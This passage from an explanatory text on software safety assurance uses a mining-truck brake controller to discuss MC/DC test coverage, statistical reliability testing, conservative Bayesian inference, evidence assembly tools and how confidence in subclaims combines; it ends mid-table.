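Suppose the company wants to put its seven-processor controller in a mining truck. The proof that seven processors can tolerate two arbitrary faults is the same for a truck, so reviewers can treat it as pre-certified. If the software hasn't changed, they can probably also accept the earlier evidence that it carries out the procedure.

They can't accept the earlier estimate of how often three processors fail together, because the truck may vibrate much more than the car, and all seven processors may be bolted to the same frame or draw power from the same supply. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers don't rely on redundancy alone to deal with common design faults. The designers also search for ways the copies could fail together and change the design to remove them. The company would have to repeat that search for the truck.

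Whoever writes the design theory can make this easier by listing known shared causes as side-claims, such as "no single power fault affects more than two processors", though no such list is sure to be complete. Gleirscher and Kugele also found a lack of research on how reusable designs improve safety claims about whole systems, so there is little basis for predicting how much review a library of design theories would save. For the truck, the company could cite the proof in one line of the main argument, but it would need a new branch, with evidence from the truck itself, to justify the claim that no more than two processors will be faulty at once.

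## Review theories: what a test result entitles anyone to claim

Before a company sells a controller for a mining truck, engineers shake it, heat it and interrupt its power. If the controller passes all 4,000 tests, the company can claim that it passed them. This is a measured claim, but the company needs a useful one, for example that the brakes will work in a quarry. A review theory justifies the step from the measured claim to the useful one. That step is easy to get wrong because the two claims can sound almost the same.

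### Where to put the armour

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where extra armour would save the most planes. On damaged planes that had returned from combat, it had found an average of 1.11 bullet holes per square foot in the engines, 1.55 in the fuel system, 1.73 in the fuselage and 1.8 in the rest of the plane.

The fuselage had the most holes of the three named parts, so it seems to need the armour. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to show why an author should write down both the measured claim and the useful claim. The measured claim would be "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage", and the useful claim would be "armour on the fuselage will do most to help planes survive". Something has to connect the claim about damage to the claim about survival.

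Anyone looking for that connection would notice that every plane in the sample had survived. The measured claim should therefore be "a plane can survive heavier damage to the fuselage than to any other part". The engines had few holes because planes with badly damaged engines didn't come back. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, advised the Air Force to put the armour where there were no holes.

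Restating the claim reversed the conclusion without changing the numbers. Wald's advice also depends on the side-claim that enemy fire hit all parts of the planes about equally. If gunners had rarely hit the engines, that alone could have explained the low count there.

The brake company could make the same mistake. If its test rig saves a record only when a test runs to the end, any test that froze the controller is missing from the file. "All 4,000 recorded tests passed" would then be true of a controller that sometimes freezes.

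### Four tests instead of eight

Many theories of testing concern coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the truck's software releases the parking brake according to this rule:

A and (B or C)

A means that the driver is pressing the brake pedal, B that she is pressing the release button, and C that she has selected a gear. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must make the decision and each condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

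There are eight combinations of A, B and C, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: pedal | B: button | C: gear | Brake releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedal, tests 1 and 3 only in the button, and tests 3 and 4 only in the gear. The outcome changes in each pair, so each condition has affected it independently. As the number of conditions in a decision grows, MC/DC avoids more of the tests needed to cover every combination. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests may be enough for MC/DC.

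Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "(A and B) or C". The truck would release its parking brake whenever somebody selected a gear, even with nobody's foot on the pedal. This faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. The company could therefore truthfully report complete coverage and no failures for a truck that could roll away.

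A different second test, with a gear selected and nothing pressed, would have exposed the mistake, and the set would still achieve MC/DC on the correct expression. So two test sets can have the same coverage on the correct expression even though only one detects this fault.

### What coverage can support

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a theory of MC/DC must explain how engineers do the testing and measure the coverage, why it is useful, what issues to consider and what claims it can support. To justify the claim that the code has no unintended functions, for example, the theory must explain where the tests came from.

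Suppose a programmer left a shortcut in the code that releases the parking brake whenever a mechanic connects a service plug. The plug isn't in the requirements, so engineers who write their tests from the requirements will never connect it, and the coverage tool will report a condition that no test has shown to matter. Somebody then has to find out whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

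If a tool generates the tests from the code instead, it will find the condition and connect the plug to cover it. Coverage will be complete, so nobody will have a reason to ask what the plug is for. The measured claim, "the tests achieved MC/DC", is the same in both situations, but only the first situation supports the useful claim about unintended functions.

Even with tests based on requirements, coverage can't show that the requirements are right or that the programmer implemented all of them. It also reveals little about arithmetic errors. On Ariane 501, the conversion to a 16-bit number failed only for large values, so a test with a small value would have covered that line without exposing the failure.

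The result also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. She could split the parking-brake rule into two lines, "T = B or C" and "release = A and T". Three tests then achieve MC/DC on both lines: pedal and button, gear alone, and pedal alone. The only test with a gear selected is now one where nobody presses the pedal, so the brake should stay on regardless of T. If the first line handled the gear wrongly, an engineer who watched only the brake would not notice.

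*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues) describes this kind of restructuring as a way to "cheat" the measure and studies its effects on four real avionics systems. *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure* (Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2008) concludes that engineers would do better to measure coverage on an inlined version of the program, in which the full expression replaces intermediate results such as T. A theory of MC/DC should specify which version to measure.

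### How many faults MC/DC tests find

People in aviation have argued about whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Critics say it finds no errors that functional testing, which checks what the software does against its requirements, would miss. Dupuy and Leveson examined this on the software of the HETE-2 satellite in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*. According to *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, Dupuy and Leveson found that adding MC/DC to functional testing improved the tests.

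Gay and colleagues investigated what happens when coverage becomes the target. They used seven systems: four pieces of avionics software from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump. For each system they made 250 faulty versions, each with one small change such as a different operator. They removed the versions that behaved exactly like the original, but could check for these only in the avionics systems.

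They then had a model checker, a program that searches through a system's possible behaviours, generate tests to achieve MC/DC. It reached between 91% and 100% coverage, depending on the system. They compared 50 sets of these tests with random sets of the same total length. The table gives the median share of faulty versions that the tests detected:

| System | MC/DC tests, checking outputs | Random tests, checking outputs | MC/DC tests, checking internal values too |
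|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 100.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 88.6% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 72.3% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% | 69.6% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 78.9% |

When the researchers checked only the outputs, which is the usual practice, random tests did better than MC/DC tests on all four avionics systems. For the first part of the cockpit display, the MC/DC tests had 100% coverage but found fewer than a fifth of the faults.

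The last column suggests why. Many of the tests did trigger a fault, but the wrong value never reached an output, as with the gear in the three-test example. The generated tests were also short and left most inputs at zero or false, so errors had little chance to spread. Random tests did badly on the other three systems because much of those systems' behaviour begins only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produce.

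The researchers also tried a stricter measure, Observable MC/DC, in which each condition must have a path to affect an output. Tests meeting this measure found 90.5% of the faults in the first part of the display. Much of this improvement may have come from having more tests, since random test sets of the same size found 83.5%. But the stricter tests did better than random ones on all seven systems when the researchers checked outputs.

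In another comparison, Gay and colleagues kept a random test only if it added coverage. For MC/DC, this helped slightly on the avionics systems. In vertical guidance, for example, the share of faults found rose from 76.6% to 81.9%. This method is closer to the official advice to write tests first and then use coverage to find what they missed. Gay and colleagues say the standard doesn't enforce that order, so following it depends on the tester's honesty.

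Small artificial changes may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. The infusion pump software had ten known real faults, most of them omissions. For example, it had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Tests generated to cover existing code can't be expected to reveal missing code. In the prescription software, a median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed because of real faults, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. These figures are percentages of tests that failed, so they don't show how many of the faults each set found.

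The experiment is strong evidence against using a coverage figure alone to claim that few faults remain. It's weaker evidence about tests that careful engineers write from requirements, because the study included no such tests. The company can still cite MC/DC for the narrower claim about unintended functions if its tests came from the requirements.

### Why 2,995 tests

To claim that the controller rarely fails, the company needs statistical testing. Engineers choose tests at random, matching how often each situation occurs in real use, and count the failures. Each test represents a demand, an occasion when the system has to act.

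Suppose the company wants to show that the controller fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If it failed on exactly one in 1,000, it would pass a single test with probability 0.999, and n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. The company needs enough tests to make that run of luck unlikely, say no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So it needs 2,995 tests with no failures. If one test fails, it needs about 4,740 tests in total to support the same claim.

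Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a controller with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the tests at most one time in 20. The chance that this particular controller is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the controller was likely to be before anyone tested it.

The same calculation applies to the 200 successful handover trials. At 95% confidence, they support only the claim that handover fails less than about 1.5% of the time. To claim that handover works whenever a processor stops, the company needs other evidence, such as the analysis of the counter.

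Even the weaker claim depends on conditions:

- The tests match real use. If most of the trials took place in a warm workshop, they reveal little about starting a truck at −20°C.
- One test doesn't affect the next. If a fault appears only after the software has run for a week, restarting the controller before every test will hide it.
- The rig notices failures. If it catches only half of them, 2,995 passes support a limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000.
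- The software stays the same. After a change, earlier passes are evidence about a different program.

### One failure in a billion hours

The number of failure-free tests needed is about three divided by the failure probability to be shown. To show fewer than one failure in a million demands, the company would need about three million tests. That may be possible for a program that runs in a fraction of a second, but regulators want a much lower failure probability for aircraft.

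A failure that would prevent an airplane from flying and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the combined working lives of all airplanes of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that these total 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate of no more than about one in a billion per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

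Bloomfield and Rushby use a less demanding standard, which requires fewer hours of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. By that standard, a billion hours (about 115,000 years) might be enough. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take more than a century. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued against relying on testing alone to establish such low failure rates, as did Littlewood and Strigini.

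Faster simulation doesn't solve the problem. If 1,000 computers each ran a simulator at 1,000 times real speed, they would finish three billion hours in about four months. But suppose the simulator left out a situation that occurs once in 100 million hours and always makes the software fail. The true failure rate would then be at least ten times the limit, and the simulation would not show it. Someone would have to show that the simulator omits nothing that matters at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which is about as hard as the original problem.

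### Starting with some confidence

Airliners fly safely without 115,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that the people who approve them already know a lot before the tests begin. Engineers have reviewed the requirements, analysed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct, so the software has a good chance of having no critical faults. If it has none, it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs.

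Rushby expresses this in a formula. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and let q be the probability that it fails on a given demand if it does have faults. The probability that it survives n demands is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first part stays the same. If p is 0.95, the software has at least a 95% chance of surviving any number of demands.

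Testing tells the assessor more about the second part. Once the software has handled k demands without failing, the probability that it will handle m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵏ].

The assessor still doesn't know q, so in Conservative Bayesian Inference she uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. That value is somewhere in the middle, because software with a very large q would almost certainly have failed in the tests, and software with a tiny q would probably survive the future demands too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a more general result for an assessor who has some idea of how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges.

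Suppose the truck's engineers are 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. They want to know its chance of running for another 100,000 hours. Treating each hour as a demand, the worst q is about one failure in 41,000 hours, and the answer is 96.4%. The next table compares this with an assessor who starts with no knowledge and treats every failure probability as equally likely:

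| Further hours without failure | No prior knowledge | 95% confident of no faults, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 98.7% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 96.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 95.3% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 95.0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that prior confidence lets engineers predict failure-free operation for ten times as many hours as they tested. But most of the resulting 96.4% confidence comes from the 95% they had before testing. For a prediction of a billion hours, the tests add almost nothing to that 95%.

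Rushby points out that the regulator of a new airplane initially needs confidence in a small fleet for perhaps six months, not a prediction for a billion hours. If there are no failures, that experience supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six months, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin. The truck company could use its 10,000 hours to justify the next 100,000 and, if those go well, use all 110,000 to justify the next 1.1 million with the same worst-case figure of 96.4%.

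Rushby contends that this is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in commercial aviation. The explanation fits the way fleets grow, but it doesn't show that the prior confidence was justified for any particular airplane. If it wasn't, the first passengers are exposed to the risk.

### Objections to the conservative method

The most serious objection is that the method, though conservative about q, needs somebody to supply p. If the truck's engineers set p to about 22%, the share of programs that never failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the same 10,000 hours would support only a 31% chance of surviving the next 100,000. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an unrepresentative starting belief can make an assessment dangerously optimistic.

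It also assumes that the demands are independent, as ordinary statistical testing does. A truck's demands may be related, for example, if it meets the hardest ones one after another on the same steep road. Salako and Muhammad say there are often good reasons to expect software's failures and successes to be related, and they cite work in which small departures from independence had a significant impact.

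They also warn that an assumption can be cautious for one claim but not for another. The worst q for predicting the next 100,000 hours isn't generally the worst for setting an upper limit on the failure probability. An engineer who changes the claim therefore has to find the worst case again.

A single failure caused by a software fault also changes the calculation. The probability that this version has no faults drops to zero, and the 95% floor no longer holds. The company can correct the fault and estimate a new p for the new version, but a reviewer should ask why the first estimate was wrong and whether the process that produced it justifies using 95% again.

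"No faults" also means only that the software meets its requirements, which may themselves be wrong.

### Dividing the review of the tests

A specialist can check much of this without seeing the truck. For MC/DC, she decides which version of the program to measure, whether tests must come from the requirements and what claims the coverage supports. For statistical testing, she checks the derivation of the 2,995 and states how much the result changes if the tests aren't independent. For the conservative method, she checks the proof that the chosen q is the worst. Reviewers can then treat these parts as pre-certified and cite them in other assurance cases.

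Whoever reviews the truck's case still has to ask how people used the theories:

- Did engineers write the tests from the requirements, or did a tool generate them from the code?
- Who decided what the correct results were, and would the rig have noticed a wrong one?
- Did the tests run on the software that is going into the truck?
- Do the tests match the way drivers will use the truck?
- What justifies the 95% prior confidence, and did the engineers already count the 10,000 test hours when they chose that number?

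The last question is probably the hardest, because no theory of testing can supply the 95%. It has to come from the rest of the case, including the reviews of requirements and the analysis of the code. If the engineers became 95% confident partly because the 10,000 hours went well, they can't use the same hours again to raise the figure to 96.4%.

The question about drivers matters most when the company moves the controller to a new vehicle. The company may have 2,995 failure-free tests based on ordinary car journeys, with a few seconds of braking at each traffic light. A loaded truck might brake continuously for 20 minutes on the way down into a quarry, so the company needs new tests drawn from quarry roads.

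## Evidence assembly: where results are gathered, checked and weighed

The quarry tests will produce thousands of results, but the main argument needs only one or two claims about them. Evidence assembly is the work of getting from the results to those claims. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people seldom recognize it as a single activity, so its tasks are divided rather arbitrarily between the argument and the data collection.

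### One judgment or many?

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the 71 objectives in DO-178C as roughly equivalent to claims that need evidence. Some objectives, such as "software load control is established", seem to need only a single judgment, which they call monolithic evidence. Others need aggregated evidence, which combines judgments about many items. To show that "test coverage of high-level requirements is achieved", somebody has to check the tests for every requirement, which means 320 checks if the truck's software has 320 high-level requirements.

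Load control also involves several judgments. DO-178C defines it as making sure that the program and its data files get into the equipment "with appropriate safeguards". Suppose the truck's controller has one program file and three files of settings. An engineer has to check that each file is the right one and arrived undamaged. If she checks only the program, the truck might run the correct program with settings for a lighter truck and brake too gently. She also needs a theory of load control that explains which safeguards are appropriate.

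Most judgments that seem to be single rest on several pieces of evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat aggregated evidence as the standard case. A reviewer who reads that load control is established should therefore ask for the list of files supporting that claim.

### Following one test campaign

Bloomfield and Rushby count a test campaign as evidence, but not an individual test. Even a campaign's results are only data until somebody connects them to a claim. Suppose the company plans 4,000 tests of software version 7. Evidence assembly might go like this:

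1. Run the tests. The engineers number all 4,000 in advance, so that a missing result leaves a gap.
2. Judge the results. The test oracle marks each test as passed, failed or undecided.
3. Measure coverage. A tool checks that each of the 320 requirements has tests and records which parts of the code they exercised.
4. Record the provenance: the versions of the software and requirements, where the tests came from, and which rig, oracle and coverage tool the engineers used.
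5. Aggregate. The 4,000 results become one total, and the 320 checks on requirements become another.
6. Bind the package. A program calculates a cryptographic checksum, a short code that depends on the contents of every file. If anyone later alters a result, the checksum will no longer match.
7. Deliver one measured claim to the main argument: "Version 7 passed all 4,000 tests, which cover all 320 high-level requirements."

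A specialist who reviews the results, the coverage report and the version records as one package can see if the results come from version 6 and the coverage report from version 7. If the main argument received them as separate items, reviewers could miss this mismatch, because neither document is wrong on its own.

The checksum protects the package only from the moment somebody calculates it. It can't show that the results were right or that the package contains all of them. Missing results are especially dangerous if a tool infers the package's expected contents from what is already there. Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studied this problem in continuous integration, where a server automatically builds and tests software after each change. Some of the server's jobs run only under certain conditions, so a missing record may mean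 that a job wasn't needed or that its result was lost.

Zhang wrote 45 small cases, 31 of which a checker ought to reject. A checker that inferred the required jobs from the surviving records wrongly accepted 12 of the 31, while one that derived them from the instructions given to the server accepted none. Zhang designed the cases to expose such mistakes, so 12 in 31 isn't an estimate of how often they happen in practice. The study also included 240 real runs from six software projects. The full method could not approve any of them, because the archives didn't show which version of the instructions had governed each run. Those projects weren't trying to certify anything, but a company that is can't assume its ordinary test archive contains enough provenance.

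### Rerunning three tests

Suppose an engineer finds that a pressure sensor on the rig was loose during three of the 4,000 tests. She tightens it and reruns those three tests on the same software.

| Part of the package | If all three pass | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual results | Three new results, with the old ones kept on file | The same |
| Provenance | New dates, the repair and the reason for the rerun | The same |
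| Total passed | 4,000 of 4,000 | 3,999 of 4,000 |
| Requirements | All 320 have tests, and all those tests pass | All 320 have tests, but at least one requirement has a failing test |
| Checksum | New | New |
| Measured claim | Same words, but linked to the new package | False |
| Useful claims that rely on it | Still supported, if the repair changed nothing else | In doubt until somebody explains the failure |

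If all three pass, whoever maintains the main argument has very little to do, but the evidence specialists must find out whether the sensor was also loose during other tests. They should keep the old results so that a reviewer can tell whether a rerun was justified or an engineer just repeated the test until it passed.

If one test fails and the programmers correct the software, the truck will ship with version 8. The company then has to repeat the other 3,999 tests or justify the claim that the correction couldn't have affected their results.

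### Inside or outside the argument?

Somebody also has to decide where this updating takes place. The software that manages the main argument could do it, and would then have access to every test result. A reviewer could trace the argument from the top claim down to one failed test and attach a defeater to that result. After the test is rerun, the software could mark every claim above the result.

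But with one node for each of the 4,000 results, the tree would be about eight times the size of the CERN case. Bloomfield and Rushby also worry that questions such as "does every requirement have a test?" would move into the argument, whose readers may know little about testing. They consider both arrangements workable and mixtures possible, but prefer separate tools for each kind of evidence, closely linked to the argument tool.

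With separate assembly, a total can hide a pattern in the results. Suppose 12 of the 4,000 results are undecided, and all 12 come from cold starts. "99.7% of tests passed" is true, but it doesn't alert the reader to a possible problem in cold weather. The company can avoid this by including results for each operating condition in the package, along with the total, and by linking the claim to the individual records. A reviewer can then trace a failure without thousands of extra nodes in the tree.

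### Tools that connect evidence to claims

Producing evidence is expensive enough to make automation attractive. *Evidential and Continuous Integration of Software Verification Tools* cites a cost of $50 to $100 per executable line of code for certification evidence under DO-178C. For a program with 20,000 such lines, the evidence would cost $1 million to $2 million.

The Evidential Tool Bus is software that runs other tools, stores their results and tracks which claims depend on them. Rushby explains in his slides *Evidential Tool Bus* that it is needed because engineers usually join their verification tools with improvised code, and other people find it almost impossible to replicate the results. Yet a company like Airbus may need to go back to a modified design in 50 years' time.

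Users of the Evidential Tool Bus write rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. A rule might state that the requirements are acceptable if somebody has validated them and translated them into formal specifications. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) wrote such rules for a car that parks itself. If the car's requirements change, the bus always re-establishes four claims: the top claim, the claim about requirements and the two claims beneath the requirements claim. Another five claims, including those about the car's object detector and path planner, may depend on the change, but the bus reruns the work for them only if the first four produce something different.

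This could save a lot of testing, but Sorokin and colleagues don't report how much. They wrote their rules by hand, covered only fragments of an assurance case, and didn't assess how likely their testing tool was to miss a failure. Each tool also needs a small program to connect it to the bus, and that program can contain mistakes. In their printed example, the program reads the car's specifications and its permitted operating conditions from the same file, though they are supposed to be separate inputs. This may only be a slip in the printed version, but in use the same mistake could lead the tool to test the wrong thing, even if the test was well documented.

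The US military research agency DARPA funded a larger programme, *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* (ARCOS), which started from the concern that human evaluators receive more evidence than they can handle, so their evaluations may be superficial, incomplete or very slow. ARCOS divided the work into generating evidence, curating it and building the assurance case. DesCert, the project by Shankar and colleagues, generates evidence. A database called the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) organizes the evidence and records its provenance.

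Varadarajan (2024), in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*, shows how the tool bus connects these parts. DesCert's tools produce results, RACK takes them in, and the workflow identifies what has changed and updates the evidence in the argument tool. If a property no longer holds, the workflow adds a defeater to the argument. This way, the truck's 4,000 results could stay outside the tree, and the one failed rerun would still appear next to the claim it casts doubt on. Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction*, report using the tool bus this way on an industrial aviation workflow.

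It is harder to find out how much time these tools save. In Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022), a leader of the RACK work hopes that, at best, engineers could propose a change in the morning and have approval to fly by lunchtime. The DesCert report of the same year postpones measuring efficiency until there is enough data on certification costs. Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, which announces a public collection of the programme's tools, gives no measured savings either.

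The tools also have to last. According to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), the code of the original tool bus last changed in 2016, though other researchers later continued the work and connected it to a widely used continuous integration system. A company that may need its evidence in 50 years should keep it in a form people can read without the tool.

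### How much did the tests add?

A well-assembled package can still contain weak evidence. Suppose the useful claim, C, is "the brake software has no serious faults", and the evidence, E, is that it passed all 4,000 tests. Reviewers need more than P(C | E), the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, to judge how much the tests contributed. If they were 90% confident in the claim before the tests and are 90% confident afterwards, the tests added nothing to their confidence.

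Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which compare two probabilities to show how far the evidence supports the claim. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

It compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it. Another comes from the codebreaker I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

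Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)],

where ¬C means that the claim is false. It compares how likely the evidence was if the software is good with how likely it was if the software is faulty. Both measures are zero if the evidence is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim.

Suppose the reviewers start at 50%. They think good software would pass all the tests 90% of the time, because the rig sometimes reports a failure that didn't happen, and that faulty software would pass them all 10% of the time. Then, using logarithms to base 10:

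- P(E) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- P(C | E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9
- Keynes(C, E) = log (0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.26
- Good(C, E) = log (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 0.95

Bloomfield and Rushby also get 0.26 on Keynes's measure for an expert whose confidence goes from 50% to 90%, and call it "rather lukewarm". That seems harsh, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible value for someone who starts at 50% is log 2, or about 0.30. Any pass mark for the measure has to take the starting point into account.

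The two measures can also put the same pieces of evidence in opposite orders:

| Change in confidence | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| From 90% to 99% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can disagree, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. They recommend using more than one, because each requires the assessor to answer a different question. To use Good's measure, she has to ask how likely the tests were to go well even if the software was faulty, which she might not otherwise have considered.

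Good gave an example of evidence that counts against the claim it seems to support. Suppose you live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black. The other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. You pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence against all ravens being black, and Good's measure is about −1. A perfect score on 4,000 tests could be misleading in a similar way if working rigs usually report a few false failures and broken ones pass everything.

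### More tests, or a different kind of evidence?

The reviewers are now 90% confident. The company can afford either another 4,000 tests of the same kind or a static analysis of the code. Call the first tests E₁ and the new evidence E₂. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rules of probability to show that

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises confidence. It is largest when E₂ would be expected if the claim is true but surprising otherwise, even to someone who has seen E₁.

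Suppose good software has a 99% chance of passing either check. If the software has a fault that the first 4,000 tests missed, similar tests will probably miss it too, say 90% of the time. The static analysis works differently and might miss it only 20% of the time.

| New evidence | Chance of a good result, given E₁ | Confidence afterwards | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 similar tests | 98.1% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
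| Static analysis | 91.1% | 97.8% | 2.2% |

The similar tests barely reduce the original 10% doubt, because almost everyone expected them to pass. The static analysis removes more than three-quarters of that doubt. Its advantage depends on the 20% figure, and different methods can miss the same problem. If nobody wrote a requirement for braking with a flat battery, tests based on the requirements will miss the problem, and so may an analysis that checks the code against the same requirements.

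### Where do the probabilities come from?

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the reviewers' probabilities are subjective, and they don't insist on numbers. They would accept a written explanation of how far the evidence raises confidence in the claim and distinguishes the claim from the alternatives. Assessors can also choose from phrases such as "confident", "neutral" and "very surprised", which the tool converts to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

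Numbers make it possible to check whether an assessor's answers are consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. By Bayes' theorem, Keynes's measure also equals log [P(E | C) / P(E)], so she can estimate it in two ways. Suppose she says that the tests raised her confidence from 50% to 90%, which gives 0.26. She also says that good software had a 90% chance of passing and that, before the tests, she gave this software an 80% chance. Those answers give only 0.05. If she stands by the second set of answers, the tests should have raised her confidence to 56%, not 90%.

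Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that people are naturally good at weighing evidence. In one experiment, people read about Linda, who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although the first cannot be more likely than the second. Bloomfield and Rushby think people were actually judging which claim the description supports better. But the description gives no reason to think that Linda works in a bank, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that an assurance case needs support for every part of a claim. A reviewer with the same instinct might accept "the brakes work on long descents and in cold starts" because the tests on descents were excellent.

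The company can also replace some of the guesses with measurements. To estimate how often faulty software would pass, engineers can plant faults in copies of the program and count how many the tests miss, as Gay and colleagues did. If the truck's tests missed 81% of them, as MC/DC tests did for one cockpit display, passing all 4,000 would raise the reviewers' confidence from 50% to only about 53%. Planted faults may not resemble real ones, but such a result would be a good reason to improve the tests before debating the initial 50%.

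## Whether separately reviewed parts can be combined into confidence in the whole

Suppose every team of specialists has finished its review of the truck. The testing reviewers are 95% confident in their claim about the software, the electronics reviewers are 95% confident in theirs about the processors, and so on. Somebody still has to decide whether to sell the truck, which none of these reviewers has considered.

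Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, mention a study in which practitioners doubted that judgments of confidence in an assurance case could be "reduced to a number". Graydon and Holloway (2016), in the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, think nobody should base a decision to deploy on such a number until researchers have shown that the method behind it works.

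Other researchers calculate a number directly from the argument and use it to judge whether the argument is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to make that judgment first, by checking that the argument is sound and resolving its defeaters. They calculate a number only afterwards, mainly to find weak points and compare arguments.

There are historical reasons both to trust and to distrust numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which a percentage might have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates of the risk that were far too low, while engineers had serious but unquantified worries about the rubber seals in cold weather.

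### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose the company supports the claim "the truck's brakes are safe" with three subclaims: they work on demand, they don't come on unasked, and the parking brake holds. A side-claim, W, says that the brakes can't be dangerous in any other way. Call the subclaims S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the parent claim C. If the step is sound, C is true whenever the other four are true, so

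P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃).

C could also be true when one of the four is false, but Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two sides as roughly equal. The rules of probability expand the right side to

P(W) × P(S₁ | W) × P(S₂ | W and S₁) × P(S₃ | W and S₁ and S₂).

If the four claims are independent, learning that some are true doesn't change the chance that the others are, and the expression becomes the product rule:

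P(W) × P(S₁) × P(S₂) × P(S₃).

With 95% confidence in each, this gives 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

Bloomfield and Rushby originally defended the product rule even for related claims. They reasoned that assessors judge each claim as part of a sound argument and so already assume the other claims are true. But a specialist who reviews the parking brake separately may never have seen the other claims, in which case her 95% confidence can't take them into account.

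The other rule adds up doubts, where doubt means one minus confidence. The chance that at least one of two claims is false is the sum of their doubts, minus the chance that both are false. It therefore can't exceed the sum. The same is true of four claims:

doubt in C ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20.

Confidence in C is therefore at least 0.80, whether or not the claims are independent. The two results are close because the doubts are small. With 90% confidence in each claim, the results would be 0.66 and 0.60.

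### Why a long argument scores badly

Now suppose that each of the four claims rests on four more, each of those on another four, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate what happens when confidence in everything at the bottom is 0.99:

| Levels of argument | Items at the bottom | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
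| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 0 |

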